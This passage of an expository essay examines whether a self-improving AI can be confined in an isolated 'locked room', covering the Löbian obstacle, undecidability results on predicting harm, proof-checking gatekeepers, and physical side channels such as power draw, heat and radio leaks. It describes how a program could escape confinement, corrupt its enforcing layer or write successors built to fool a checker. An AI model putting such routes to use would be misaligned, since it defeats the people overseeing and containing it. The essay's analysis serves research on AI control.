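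Even in the Gödel machine, a small enforcing layer stops a new program from overwriting the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs. Since every physical computer makes occasional mistakes, Schmidhuber thinks a realistic machine would have to work with statements that are true with some probability, which reintroduces ε. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, from 2006, nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine. Researchers have since run programs that rewrite themselves, but without the proofs a Gödel machine requires.

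There is also a logical problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 while studying what they called tiling agents. A property "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like a pattern of tiles. The problem comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with a simple two-part agent. A "suggester", which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes an action and a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback, which could be to do nothing.

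Now suppose that the proposed action, a, replaces the agent with a new one of the same design, whose policy is π′. After observing o, the agent evaluates a as

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The sum runs over everything the successor might observe next, and each of its terms is the probability of an observation times the expected utility of the successor's response. The separate first term covers the possibility that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down. P′(∗) is the probability that this happens, and EU′∗ is the utility if it does. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that EU(o, a) is at least the expected utility of its own fallback.

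1. The new agent's fallback, allowing for a possible breakdown, is at least as good as the old agent's fallback.
2. In every situation, the new agent either takes its own fallback or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good.
3. Whatever the new agent proves is true.

The first step is a fact about the environment, and the agent can establish the second by reading its successor's code. The third step is the difficult one. Let T be the axiom system the agent uses for its proofs, and suppose the successor also uses T. The third step then requires T to prove, for each relevant statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem shows that a system like T can prove this about φ only if it can prove φ. Here φ is the claim that some action is at least as good as the new fallback, and the agent needs the third step for every action. The agent would therefore have to be able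 to prove that the new fallback is the worst available option in every situation.

If the designers add the third step as an axiom for all statements, T becomes inconsistent. When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about itself. If the designers leave the axiom out, the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

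Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show that the difficulty is more than a technicality. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of mathematics cannot trust its future self in this way, so it presses the button.

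One way around the obstacle is to use a series of systems. T₀ is standard mathematics, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven replacements it reaches T₀ and can't approve any more.

Fallenstein found a better series, in which each system can prove that the next one is reliable and the numbers never run out. It works for claims of the form "for every time ℓ, some condition holds up to ℓ", where a computer could check each case. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ. "Nothing has left the room by time ℓ" also has the right form, as long as a computer could simulate the modelled world. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) proved a similar result for worlds that a particular kind of cause-and-effect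 diagram can describe.

Fallenstein and Soares think that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. This is compatible with Schmidhuber's theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent and concerns any change that the machine makes. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, and without that proof it may be unable to prove that a change is worthwhile. For all it can prove, an inconsistency might later lead its present software to adopt the best possible policy by luck, so it cannot show that switching now is strictly better. A Gödel machine might therefore be safe in how it changes itself but never make an interesting change.

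Some later replies change the arrangement but not the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the second agent only to think and not to act, or, for a machine that modifies itself, putting some of its code off limits. Both restrictions are close to confinement. In the locked room, the engineer could add a proof checker to the enforcing layer that starts a successor only if it comes with a proof of S. No program would then have to verify the next one's reasoning, because the same checker would examine them all. The engineer would trust the checker's axioms once, as with the rest of the layer. The engineer would still need to define S precisely, because with a badly chosen S the checker would approve the wrong programs every time.

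Other researchers have looked for a better kind of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on these logics. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use probability, where Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. They sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

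Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. In their most realistic version, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force further self-modifications. The agent must also either overestimate the value of its future choices or estimate it as accurately as if it had already made them. Demski and colleagues compare such an accurate estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The programs in the locked room could break the first assumption within an hour, since each one can rewrite everything. The sketch also leaves out the hardware, which is assumed to run the software faithfully.

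In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) thinks that researchers have paid too much attention to the Löbian obstacle. Bukatin found few other studies of which properties survive self-modification, and considers the obstacle just one of many reasons why proofs cannot give absolute guarantees. A formal description may not match reality, and people may make mistakes during verification, as Bukatin says they did before the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Bukatin suggests making changes gradually, for instance by running new components slowly at first and speeding them up as confidence grows.

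In the locked room, the layer could give a new program one minute instead of an hour. That would help only if somebody used the extra time to check the program. Bukatin's criticism seems fair for people who want to build a reliable self-improving AI. The obstacle matters even less to someone who only wants to confine such an AI, because nobody outside the room relies on what the programs can prove about each other.

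### Where the induction can fail

The induction depends on the layer confining a program whatever is in memory when it starts. Tests on a freshly cleared machine do not establish this, because every program after the first starts with whatever its predecessors left behind. Lampson's rule against memory does not help within a single day in the room. Erasing everything except the successor would not be enough either, because a successor a billion bits long can carry up to a billion bits of information in its own code. Orseau and Ring mention that a policy could keep its latest observation by writing it into the code of the next one.

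Limits on each program may therefore not be enough. If the layer gives each program an hour of computing, ten programs that pass their work from one to the next have ten hours in total. Leaks through a covert channel also add up across programs. An inspector who examines each program without its data might approve ten programs that together do something the inspector would have rejected. The engineer should set limits for the whole run and prove that they hold whatever the memory contains.

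The induction covers all programs, so it still holds as they become more capable, but their growing ability weakens most of the evidence for its assumption. An engineer who trusts the layer because of a proof can trust it equally with the first program and the hundredth, but one who trusts it because ten programs have failed to get out may not be able to trust it with the eleventh. Suppose the layer has a flaw, the first program has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and the chance doubles with each replacement. The chance that any program has found the flaw is about 0.1% after ten programs and about 73% after twenty. The doubling is invented, but the example shows how a long clean record can come just before a failure.

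The locked room puts some limits on a program's growth. In Orseau and Ring's final model, the designers limit the length of the first policy only, and the environment determines how large later ones become. In the locked room, the layer can restrict every successor to the same memory and processor. A program there can improve its software, but it cannot spend ten years building better hardware, as a Gödel machine might.

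The most serious weak point is the assumption that no program can alter the layer. If p(t) changes it, the next turn runs under a different layer, and the engineer has proved nothing about that one. The proof therefore has to cover the software that starts the programs, the settings it reads and the firmware underneath, as well as the walls between the program and the outside. Fallenstein and Soares represent such a breakdown in their equation as P′(∗), but the equation does not determine its value, which for the locked room depends on physics and engineering. Orseau and Ring observe that an agent inside the world cannot compute anything without affecting its environment, and the closest part of that environment is the machine that confines it.

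Hardware faults and repairs can also change the layer, even if the program doesn't. With a one-in-a-million chance each hour of a fault that breaks it, the layer would have the same 37% chance of surviving a million hours, although the engineer can reduce the risk by replacing ageing parts and switching the machine off in the evening. Each time people update the layer, they have to prove it sound again, and they may get it wrong. If each update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, there is about a 90% chance that ten updates introduce none. But people decide how often to update the layer, whereas the program may replace itself as often as the clock allows.

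## Whether harm can be ruled out before the program runs

The enforcing layer does not have to predict what a program will do. An engineer would need that prediction to screen programs in advance and run only the harmless ones, which might make confinement unnecessary. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The title suggests the much stronger claim that confinement is also impossible.

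### The halting problem

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will stop or run forever. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

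The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program would stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

1. Suppose there is one, D. For any program p and input x, D(p, x) finishes and gives the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program G that takes the text of a program n, computes D(n, n) and does the opposite. If the verdict is "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", G stops.
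3. Run G on its own text. If D's verdict on this run is "stops", G runs forever, and if the verdict is "runs forever", G stops. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no procedure finishes with the right answer in every case. Whether a program will ever halt is one such question. Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it stop, but no amount of waiting can prove that a program will run forever.

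Forbidding engineers from running a program on its own text would not make it possible to tell in general whether programs will stop. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that does not use self-reference. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No such method exists, so there is no general way to tell whether a program that searches for a solution will ever stop.

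None of this makes any particular program unpredictable. A program that prints one line and finishes is easy to predict, and people can sometimes settle much harder cases one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a tiny abstract machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other machines of that size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Researchers settled the last of them in 2024.

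### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone has defined harm precisely. They write R for a program and D for its input, which for a very capable AI might be the state of the whole world. Harm(R, D) is a procedure that outputs "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. They show that this procedure would solve the halting problem.

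1. Take any program T and input I.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I. If that run finishes, HaltHarm carries out HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. The first part harms nobody, because T is only computing. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. If Harm existed, anyone could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops on I. That would work for every T and I, which Turing showed to be impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

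They next define a procedure called Control, which allows a program to run if and only if it is harmless. Control consults Harm, but a cleverer design would not help. Any procedure that always finishes and allows exactly the harmless programs could also be used to determine whether a program is harmful, by checking whether the procedure allows it.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could simulate any program on any input and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable" and write in their abstract that total containment is impossible in principle.

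The conclusion depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A room that never lets the machine act on the world fails this test because it also blocks harmless actions, though Lampson would have called the machine confined.

The proof also assumes isolation. Step 3 works because a Turing machine, in the paper's words, "is isolated from the external world". The paper also states that a procedure for predicting harm would have to simulate the program in isolation, so that the prediction itself hurts no one. Its discussion begins with people who have contained a superintelligence perfectly and want to know whether to let it out. The theorem shows that no general test can answer that question, which is a problem for anyone planning to release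 the AI but isn't evidence that the container would fail.

HaltHarm would be harmless in the locked room if the enforcing layer worked. When T stopped, the machine would try to carry out HarmHumans(), but nothing outside would depend on what it did. No program in the room would have an operation that harms the people outside, so the assumption behind the theorem would be false. Ignoring any harm the computer does regardless of which program it runs, a checker that output "harmless" for every program would always be right. The difficult question would then be whether the layer blocks every channel. The layer is one fixed system, and its designers can build it with a proof in mind, as the designers of seL4 did.

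### What a program computes and how

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to a broader result, Rice's theorem of 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which resembles the one about harm. To find out whether T stops on I, build a program that runs T on I and then behaves like some program that has the property. If T never stops, the new program computes nothing. A procedure that could detect the property would therefore reveal whether T stops. (If computing nothing counts as having the property, the same proof works with the roles reversed.)

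Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem does not apply to how a program computes its results. Whether a program has exactly ten internal states, for example, is easy to check. Confinement in Lampson's sense depends partly on such details. Two programs might print the same page, but one might briefly write a secret into memory that somebody else can read, or the two might make the fan in the locked room run at different speeds. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not prove containment undecidable, but still suspects that it is.

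The proof with HaltHarm does not use Rice's theorem, but Fox's point affects it too. If merely running T can leak something harmful, HaltHarm may do harm even when T never stops, and step 3 fails. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore have to assume that the machine has no covert channels to prove their theorem.

### Checkers that may refuse

A month after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers are interested in particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to verify, and could in principle design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

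Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification and dismissed it because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They thought that an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty would have to be too general to verify this way. They may be right about the practical difficulty, but their theorem does not establish it. CSER concedes that a complex program can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice.

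The theorem does not rule out the proof checker that the engineer could add to the enforcing layer, because the checker can refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety. If its axioms and its definition of harm are right, its only mistakes are refusals of harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that in the best case people must accept a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful, but a cautious checker can make sure that none of the errors are dangerous.

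An accurate checker must refuse some safe programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. An accurate checker cannot approve this program, so the program behaves well. A person who trusts the checker can therefore see that the program is safe, even though the checker cannot certify it. Pérez-Acle shows that any finite set of sound rules about n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about the same length.

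Pérez-Acle also compares different kinds of rules. If a program must never open a safe, watching the program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. Confidentiality is harder to check. Suppose a program receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report whichever it gets. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and when one is shorter, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished writing it or is just slow. So no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

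This confidentiality rule is close to noninterference. No general method can establish it by reading arbitrary programs, so it helps that the seL4 proof requires examining only the kernel.

Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper should use a checkable list instead of trying to classify every program. The list must include every program the gatekeeper is obliged to allow and none that it must refuse, but it can include or omit any others. In the locked room, the engineer isn't obliged to allow any particular successor. If the checker refuses one, the layer starts the default program and the engineer loses an hour.

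### Computer viruses and isolation

Fred Cohen, one of the first people to study computer viruses, had described the same trade-off decades earlier. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered a program that runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as not a virus. The detector is therefore always wrong about it. Detecting viruses by their behavior has the same problem, because what counts as an attack in one program may be normal in another. Cohen's example is a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that compiles a new version of itself. It counts as a virus under his definition, which covers any program that modifies others to include a possibly evolved copy of itself.

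This example matters for self-modifying AI because a program can legitimately write an altered version of itself. Cohen also proved that no procedure can always tell whether two evolved versions of a program are equivalent. Engineers therefore cannot rely on a general test to show that a successor does the same thing as the program it replaces. Cohen noted that a detector can be built for any particular virus, and that in practice people might accept many false alarms to catch most viruses.

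Cohen concluded in the journal version of *Computer Viruses* (1987) that "the only provably 'safe' policy as of this time is isolationism". A virus cannot spread between two groups of users who share no information, even if nobody has recognised it. Cohen found isolation unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. He also set covert channels aside, so his guarantee covers only the ordinary routes by which users share information.

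Cohen expected even less drastic protections to lead to isolation over time. A system can track which users have influenced a file and restrict its use accordingly, but he thought that exact tracking would take too long to be practical. A system that relies on cautious estimates will sometimes block harmless sharing, and it becomes less useful for sharing as these restrictions accumulate. A cautious checker of AI programs could also become less useful if nobody can find proofs for the programs people most want to run.

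### What a time limit changes

The halting problem assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If a program has an hour to run, a checker can simulate that hour. Even without a time limit, a machine with M bits of memory, counting everything it stores, can be in at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so the checker can stop there. The table shows how much computation it takes to check by simulation a machine whose every step depends only on its current state and any input.

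| Limit on the program | Is a checker that is always right possible? | Most steps the simulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No limit |
| M bits of memory, no input | Yes | About 2^M |
| T steps, no input | Yes | About T |
| T steps, any input of L bits | Yes | About 2^L × T |

The memory limit is little practical help. For just 300 bits, 2^M is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The time limit is much more useful, as long as the checker knows the input. If the program will read an unknown eight-character (64-bit) word, simulating an hour for every possible word would take about two quadrillion years on one computer of the same speed.

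The locked room has no input after the morning, so one simulation can cover all the successors that run that day. Self-replacement therefore makes the question no harder to decide. But the simulation takes about a day on a similar computer, and no general shortcut exists. Suppose a checker could always tell within half an hour whether a program with a one-hour time limit would do something forbidden. Someone could write a program that spends half an hour running the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong. Pérez-Acle uses this argument to prove that a checker that is always right must spend essentially the whole time limit on some programs.

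A faster computer would finish the simulation sooner, but it would still be running the AI. If the AI might exploit a flaw in the machine that runs it, it might do so during the simulation as well. Simulation can help people decide what to let out of confinement, but the engineer would need a second isolated computer for the check, with the same requirements as the first.

Most programs are easier to judge than this worst case. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is atypical and comes from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is less reassuring for an AI that writes its own successors than for ordinary software, since the AI might have a reason to write a successor that the checker gets wrong.

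*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows a similar limit for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. Deciding whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility is as hard as the halting problem. An efficient procedure that uses random choices can check for violations within a fixed number of steps, but this doesn't rule out later violations. Such a procedure is compatible with Pérez-Acle's result because it can be efficient in the technical sense and still have to simulate every step.

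### AI that must stop

Some researchers want to build the time limit into the AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties, and ensuring that every system eventually stops. An ordinary neural network already stops after each calculation, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic.

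An agent that calls the network repeatedly may never stop, even though each call does. Similarly, every program in the locked room ends within the hour, but the chain of programs would continue indefinitely if nobody cut the power. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter for the whole system, or a mechanism inside the AI that eventually forces it into a final state.

They also suggest giving the AI a utility function with a growing penalty for time,

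U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is the cost of having run for time t. After some point, C(t) exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting, but it only gives the AI a reason to stop. The AI may pursue its goals badly, or write a successor with a different utility function. A clock in the enforcing layer stops the program whatever its goals are.

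Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always stop. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes stops on every input, but whether it will ever report "no" is again Goldbach's conjecture. For safety to be decidable, the possible inputs must also be limited, as in Melo and colleagues' example of a neural network with fixed-length inputs. They acknowledge that even then, checking every input is usually impractical.

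Their more practical proposal is to have a "judge" program check each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless default. The AI must stop before the judge examines its output, but nobody has to predict the AI's future behavior. In the locked room, the judge could read the printed page before the engineer does. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty. Even a perfect judge would check only the page and would do nothing about the noise from the fan.

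### The wider case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2017 containment guidelines, argues more generally in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can hope at best for "Safer AI". He says researchers have never shown that the control problem is solvable, though computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before committing resources to it. He also thinks partial safety is not good enough when the possible harm includes human extinction.

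Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for this case would also work for easier ones. However, a proof that the worst case is impossible to control doesn't show that easier cases are too. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence with access to the world, people might still be able to confine a program with a fixed processor and no network. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that deterministic systems are much easier to control.

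Yampolskiy mentions restricted environments only briefly, and calls methods that limit what an AI can do "at best temporary safety measures". This is a reasonable judgement about how people are likely to behave, since they will want to benefit from an expensive AI and will be tempted to relax the restrictions. But it does not prove that an isolated machine must leak. He defines the control problem as staying safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". An AI that nobody ever hears from provides no such benefit, so perfect isolation would not solve the problem as he defines it, even if it worked forever.

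## Heat, power and other physical traces

A computer that never communicates with anyone still gives off heat, so it fails the "no difference" standard as soon as the engineer switches it on. Better components would reduce the heat, but in 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that any machine that erases information must give off some.

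### The heat from an erased bit

Landauer imagined a one-bit memory made of a particle and two hollows with a hump between them. The particle represents 0 in the left hollow and 1 in the right. To reset the memory, the machine must leave the particle on the right, wherever it started. If the particle's position is known, this need not use any energy overall, because the machine can push the particle over the hump and recover the energy on the way down. But computers normally apply the same operation whatever the data are.

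Without friction, no single operation can bring a particle to the same final state from either of two starting positions. The laws of mechanics also work backwards, so the reversed operation would have to take a particle from one state to two different places. Friction removes this problem by letting the particle lose energy as heat.

The minimum heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot fall on average.

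1. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. After the reset the memory certainly holds 1, so its entropy is zero.
3. The surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. At temperature T, this normally means that they receive heat Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

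Nobody tested Landauer's limit directly for about fifty years. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment in which a laser held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre wide, at one of two positions in water. To erase the record of which position the bead was in, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's movements and averaged it over a few hundred runs. The average fell towards Landauer's limit as they made the erasure slower.

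The bead did not always end up on the correct side, so Bérut and colleagues had to allow for incomplete erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure by tracking a particle with a camera and steering it with voltages. Extrapolating to very slow cycles, they found that erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. When they moved the barrier in the same way but erased nothing, the work was only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is good evidence that the work goes into erasing rather than handling the particle. Single runs sometimes took less work than the limit, which applies only to the average.

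At the Landauer limit, a machine that erased a billion billion bits a second would release only about three thousandths of a watt of heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times the limit. Nearly all the heat in the locked room therefore comes from ordinary inefficiency.

### Computing without erasing

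A computer could avoid the heat that Landauer's principle attributes to erasure by never erasing anything. Landauer considered this, but thought that the machine would fill up with intermediate results. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, later solved this problem by having the computer keep its input, calculate the answer, copy it to blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, says that any deterministic computation can be reprogrammed in this way and need not take much more time or memory.

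Bennett's method avoids steps like the hourly erasure of the old program in the locked room. A reversible version would have to keep enough information to reconstruct every earlier program. The first program and the original data would be enough, since everything else can be computed from them. To leave the machine blank in the evening, the engineer would still have to erase whatever the chain had produced.

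Reversible computing lowers the minimum energy loss per step towards zero, but most designs reach zero only if they run infinitely slowly. Bennett also describes an idealised computer made of colliding balls, which could run at constant speed without losing energy. It would need complete isolation from outside disturbances, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that small errors would build up with each collision. Correcting them would make the machine irreversible.

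Bennett's other design uses the random jostling of molecules to carry a calculation forward. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that he was wrong to call it thermodynamically reversible, because a calculation with n stages creates at least k ln n of entropy. Even if they are right, this minimum would have almost no effect on the temperature of the room. For a billion billion stages, it equals the minimum entropy created by erasing about 60 bits.

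Practical reversible computers are far from either limit. In 2025, a test chip called Ice River used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, but it still turned electricity into heat. Even a computer that gave off no heat would weigh something, and somebody would have had to build it.

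### Having an effect and carrying information

If the computer in the locked room draws exactly one kilowatt for a week, it uses 168 kilowatt-hours, which someone has to generate and pay for, and it warms the building. These are effects on the world, but if the computer draws the same power whatever it runs, nobody can tell from the electricity bill or the heat which program it ran.

Now suppose the draw varies between 400 watts when the program is idle and a kilowatt when it is busy. The weekly total can be anything from about 67 to 168 kilowatt-hours, so the surroundings depend on the program. A meter that can distinguish m levels and takes r readings can reveal at most

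r × log₂ m

bits. One weekly reading in whole kilowatt-hours has 102 possible values here and reveals at most about 7 bits. A meter that reads the power every second to the nearest watt can distinguish 601 levels. It takes 604,800 readings in a week, so the limit is about 5.6 million bits.

If the engineer holds the power draw within a watt of one kilowatt, the variation is 300 times smaller, but the same meter can still distinguish three levels. The limit falls only to about a million bits, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of levels. A more sensitive meter would raise the limit again. Once the variation is well below the background noise, the leak slows sharply, but as Lampson pointed out, noise alone does not stop it.

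The simplest way to keep the power draw steady is to run the equipment at its maximum all the time, with a heater using whatever power the processor doesn't. In this example, the heater would waste 600 watts when the computer was idle. The heater's control has to respond quickly enough that the processor's changes in power use never show outside, and it becomes part of the enforcing layer. Even steady total power is not enough if programs that use the same kilowatt heat different parts of the chip or produce different sounds or radio emissions.

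Shielding weakens these other traces. A metal enclosure can block most radio emissions, but it does little to stop vibration, and the room still needs openings for electricity and cooling. Even if a shield lets through only a millionth of a signal's power, what gets out still depends on the program. Whether the shielding is good enough depends on the noise outside, the best instrument anyone might use, and how long they can listen. Another approach is to encrypt the computation, so that its traces reveal only scrambled data.

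In Bennett's account of Landauer's principle, a computer and its surroundings together obey reversible laws, so they cannot destroy information. When the computer erases a bit, the difference between 0 and 1 remains in tiny details of the surroundings, such as the motion of molecules. In this strict physical sense, a machine that erases different data under different programs fails "no dependence" even if its power draw is perfectly steady.

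Nobody can reconstruct the program from the motion of molecules in the corridor. Landauer thought that energy loss in computers was useful because it removes unnecessary details of a signal's history from the signals that the computer goes on to use. An engineer can therefore aim to make only measurable quantities, such as temperature, power and sound, independent of the program. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly give up on tracking every particle in the world and use a list of variables instead.

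### Circuits that relied on unplanned physics

Two experiments at the University of Sussex suggest how hard it is to complete such a list. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson used an automatic search to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, which software can rewire by changing settings in its memory. The circuit had to give one output for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. It used 100 cells in a corner of the chip and had no clock. Each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones, and many people thought that such a circuit could not tell them apart.

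Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. A computer loaded each one into the chip and scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones. The computer then bred a new set from the better circuits, with random changes. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

When Thompson analysed the circuit, he found that only 32 cells mattered. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked worse when he held their values constant. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic effects on neighbouring cells. The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but faltered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory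 windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in this case at 25 kilohertz. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in many different ways. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the board's printed wiring as an aerial. The scoring made this possible by rewarding strong output, even if it was noise.

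Other circuits on the board depended on the laboratory equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. A simulation of a typical oscillator failed to oscillate, although it included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected.

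These results are strong evidence that a designer's model can omit physical effects that matter. Neither search was set up to look for such effects or needed any understanding of physics. Both kept whatever raised the score. The radio result also shows that ordinary computers can affect a circuit that isn't connected to them, but it doesn't show that the signals revealed what those computers were calculating.

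Both searches could rearrange the connections in a real circuit and measure the result after every change. Engineers usually prevent such behaviour by dividing a system into parts and restricting how they interact, but Thompson deliberately left those restrictions out. A confined program on a normal processor, by contrast, can choose instructions but can't change how the transistors are connected. It can still change the machine's power use and heat, but in the locked room it gets no score showing whether anything in the corridor has responded.

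The difference is smaller inside the room. If the computer gives the program readings from clocks or temperature sensors, successive versions of the program could learn how their machine behaves physically and pass that knowledge on. The engineer can reduce this risk by removing sensors the program doesn't need and keeping the settings of any reconfigurable hardware inside the enforcing layer. Neither experiment tested a program under these restrictions.

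### Why no list of channels is known to be complete

Lampson expected the list of channels to be finite, but Bird and Layzell argue that a physical device can respond to an unlimited range of disturbances, and that nobody can specify in advance which of them will be useful. A simulation, by contrast, contains only the influences its programmer includes, and the model behind a proof like seL4's is limited in the same way.

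A physicist could write a fairly short list of what might carry a signal through a wall, such as electric current, radiation, sound, heat and moving matter. The list of ways a program might alter each of these is much longer, so it is better to limit the carriers than to look for every mechanism. An enclosure that weakens radio waves across a wide range of frequencies also weakens radio leaks that nobody has thought of. But the instruments used to test the enclosure have limited range and sensitivity, and the tests can't show that the list of carriers is complete.

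### What an air gap removes

Under the standard definition of an air gap, two systems have no physical connection and people move any data between them by hand. This wording does not exclude a wireless link. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a discussion in which Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" for the security rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets standards for website certificates.

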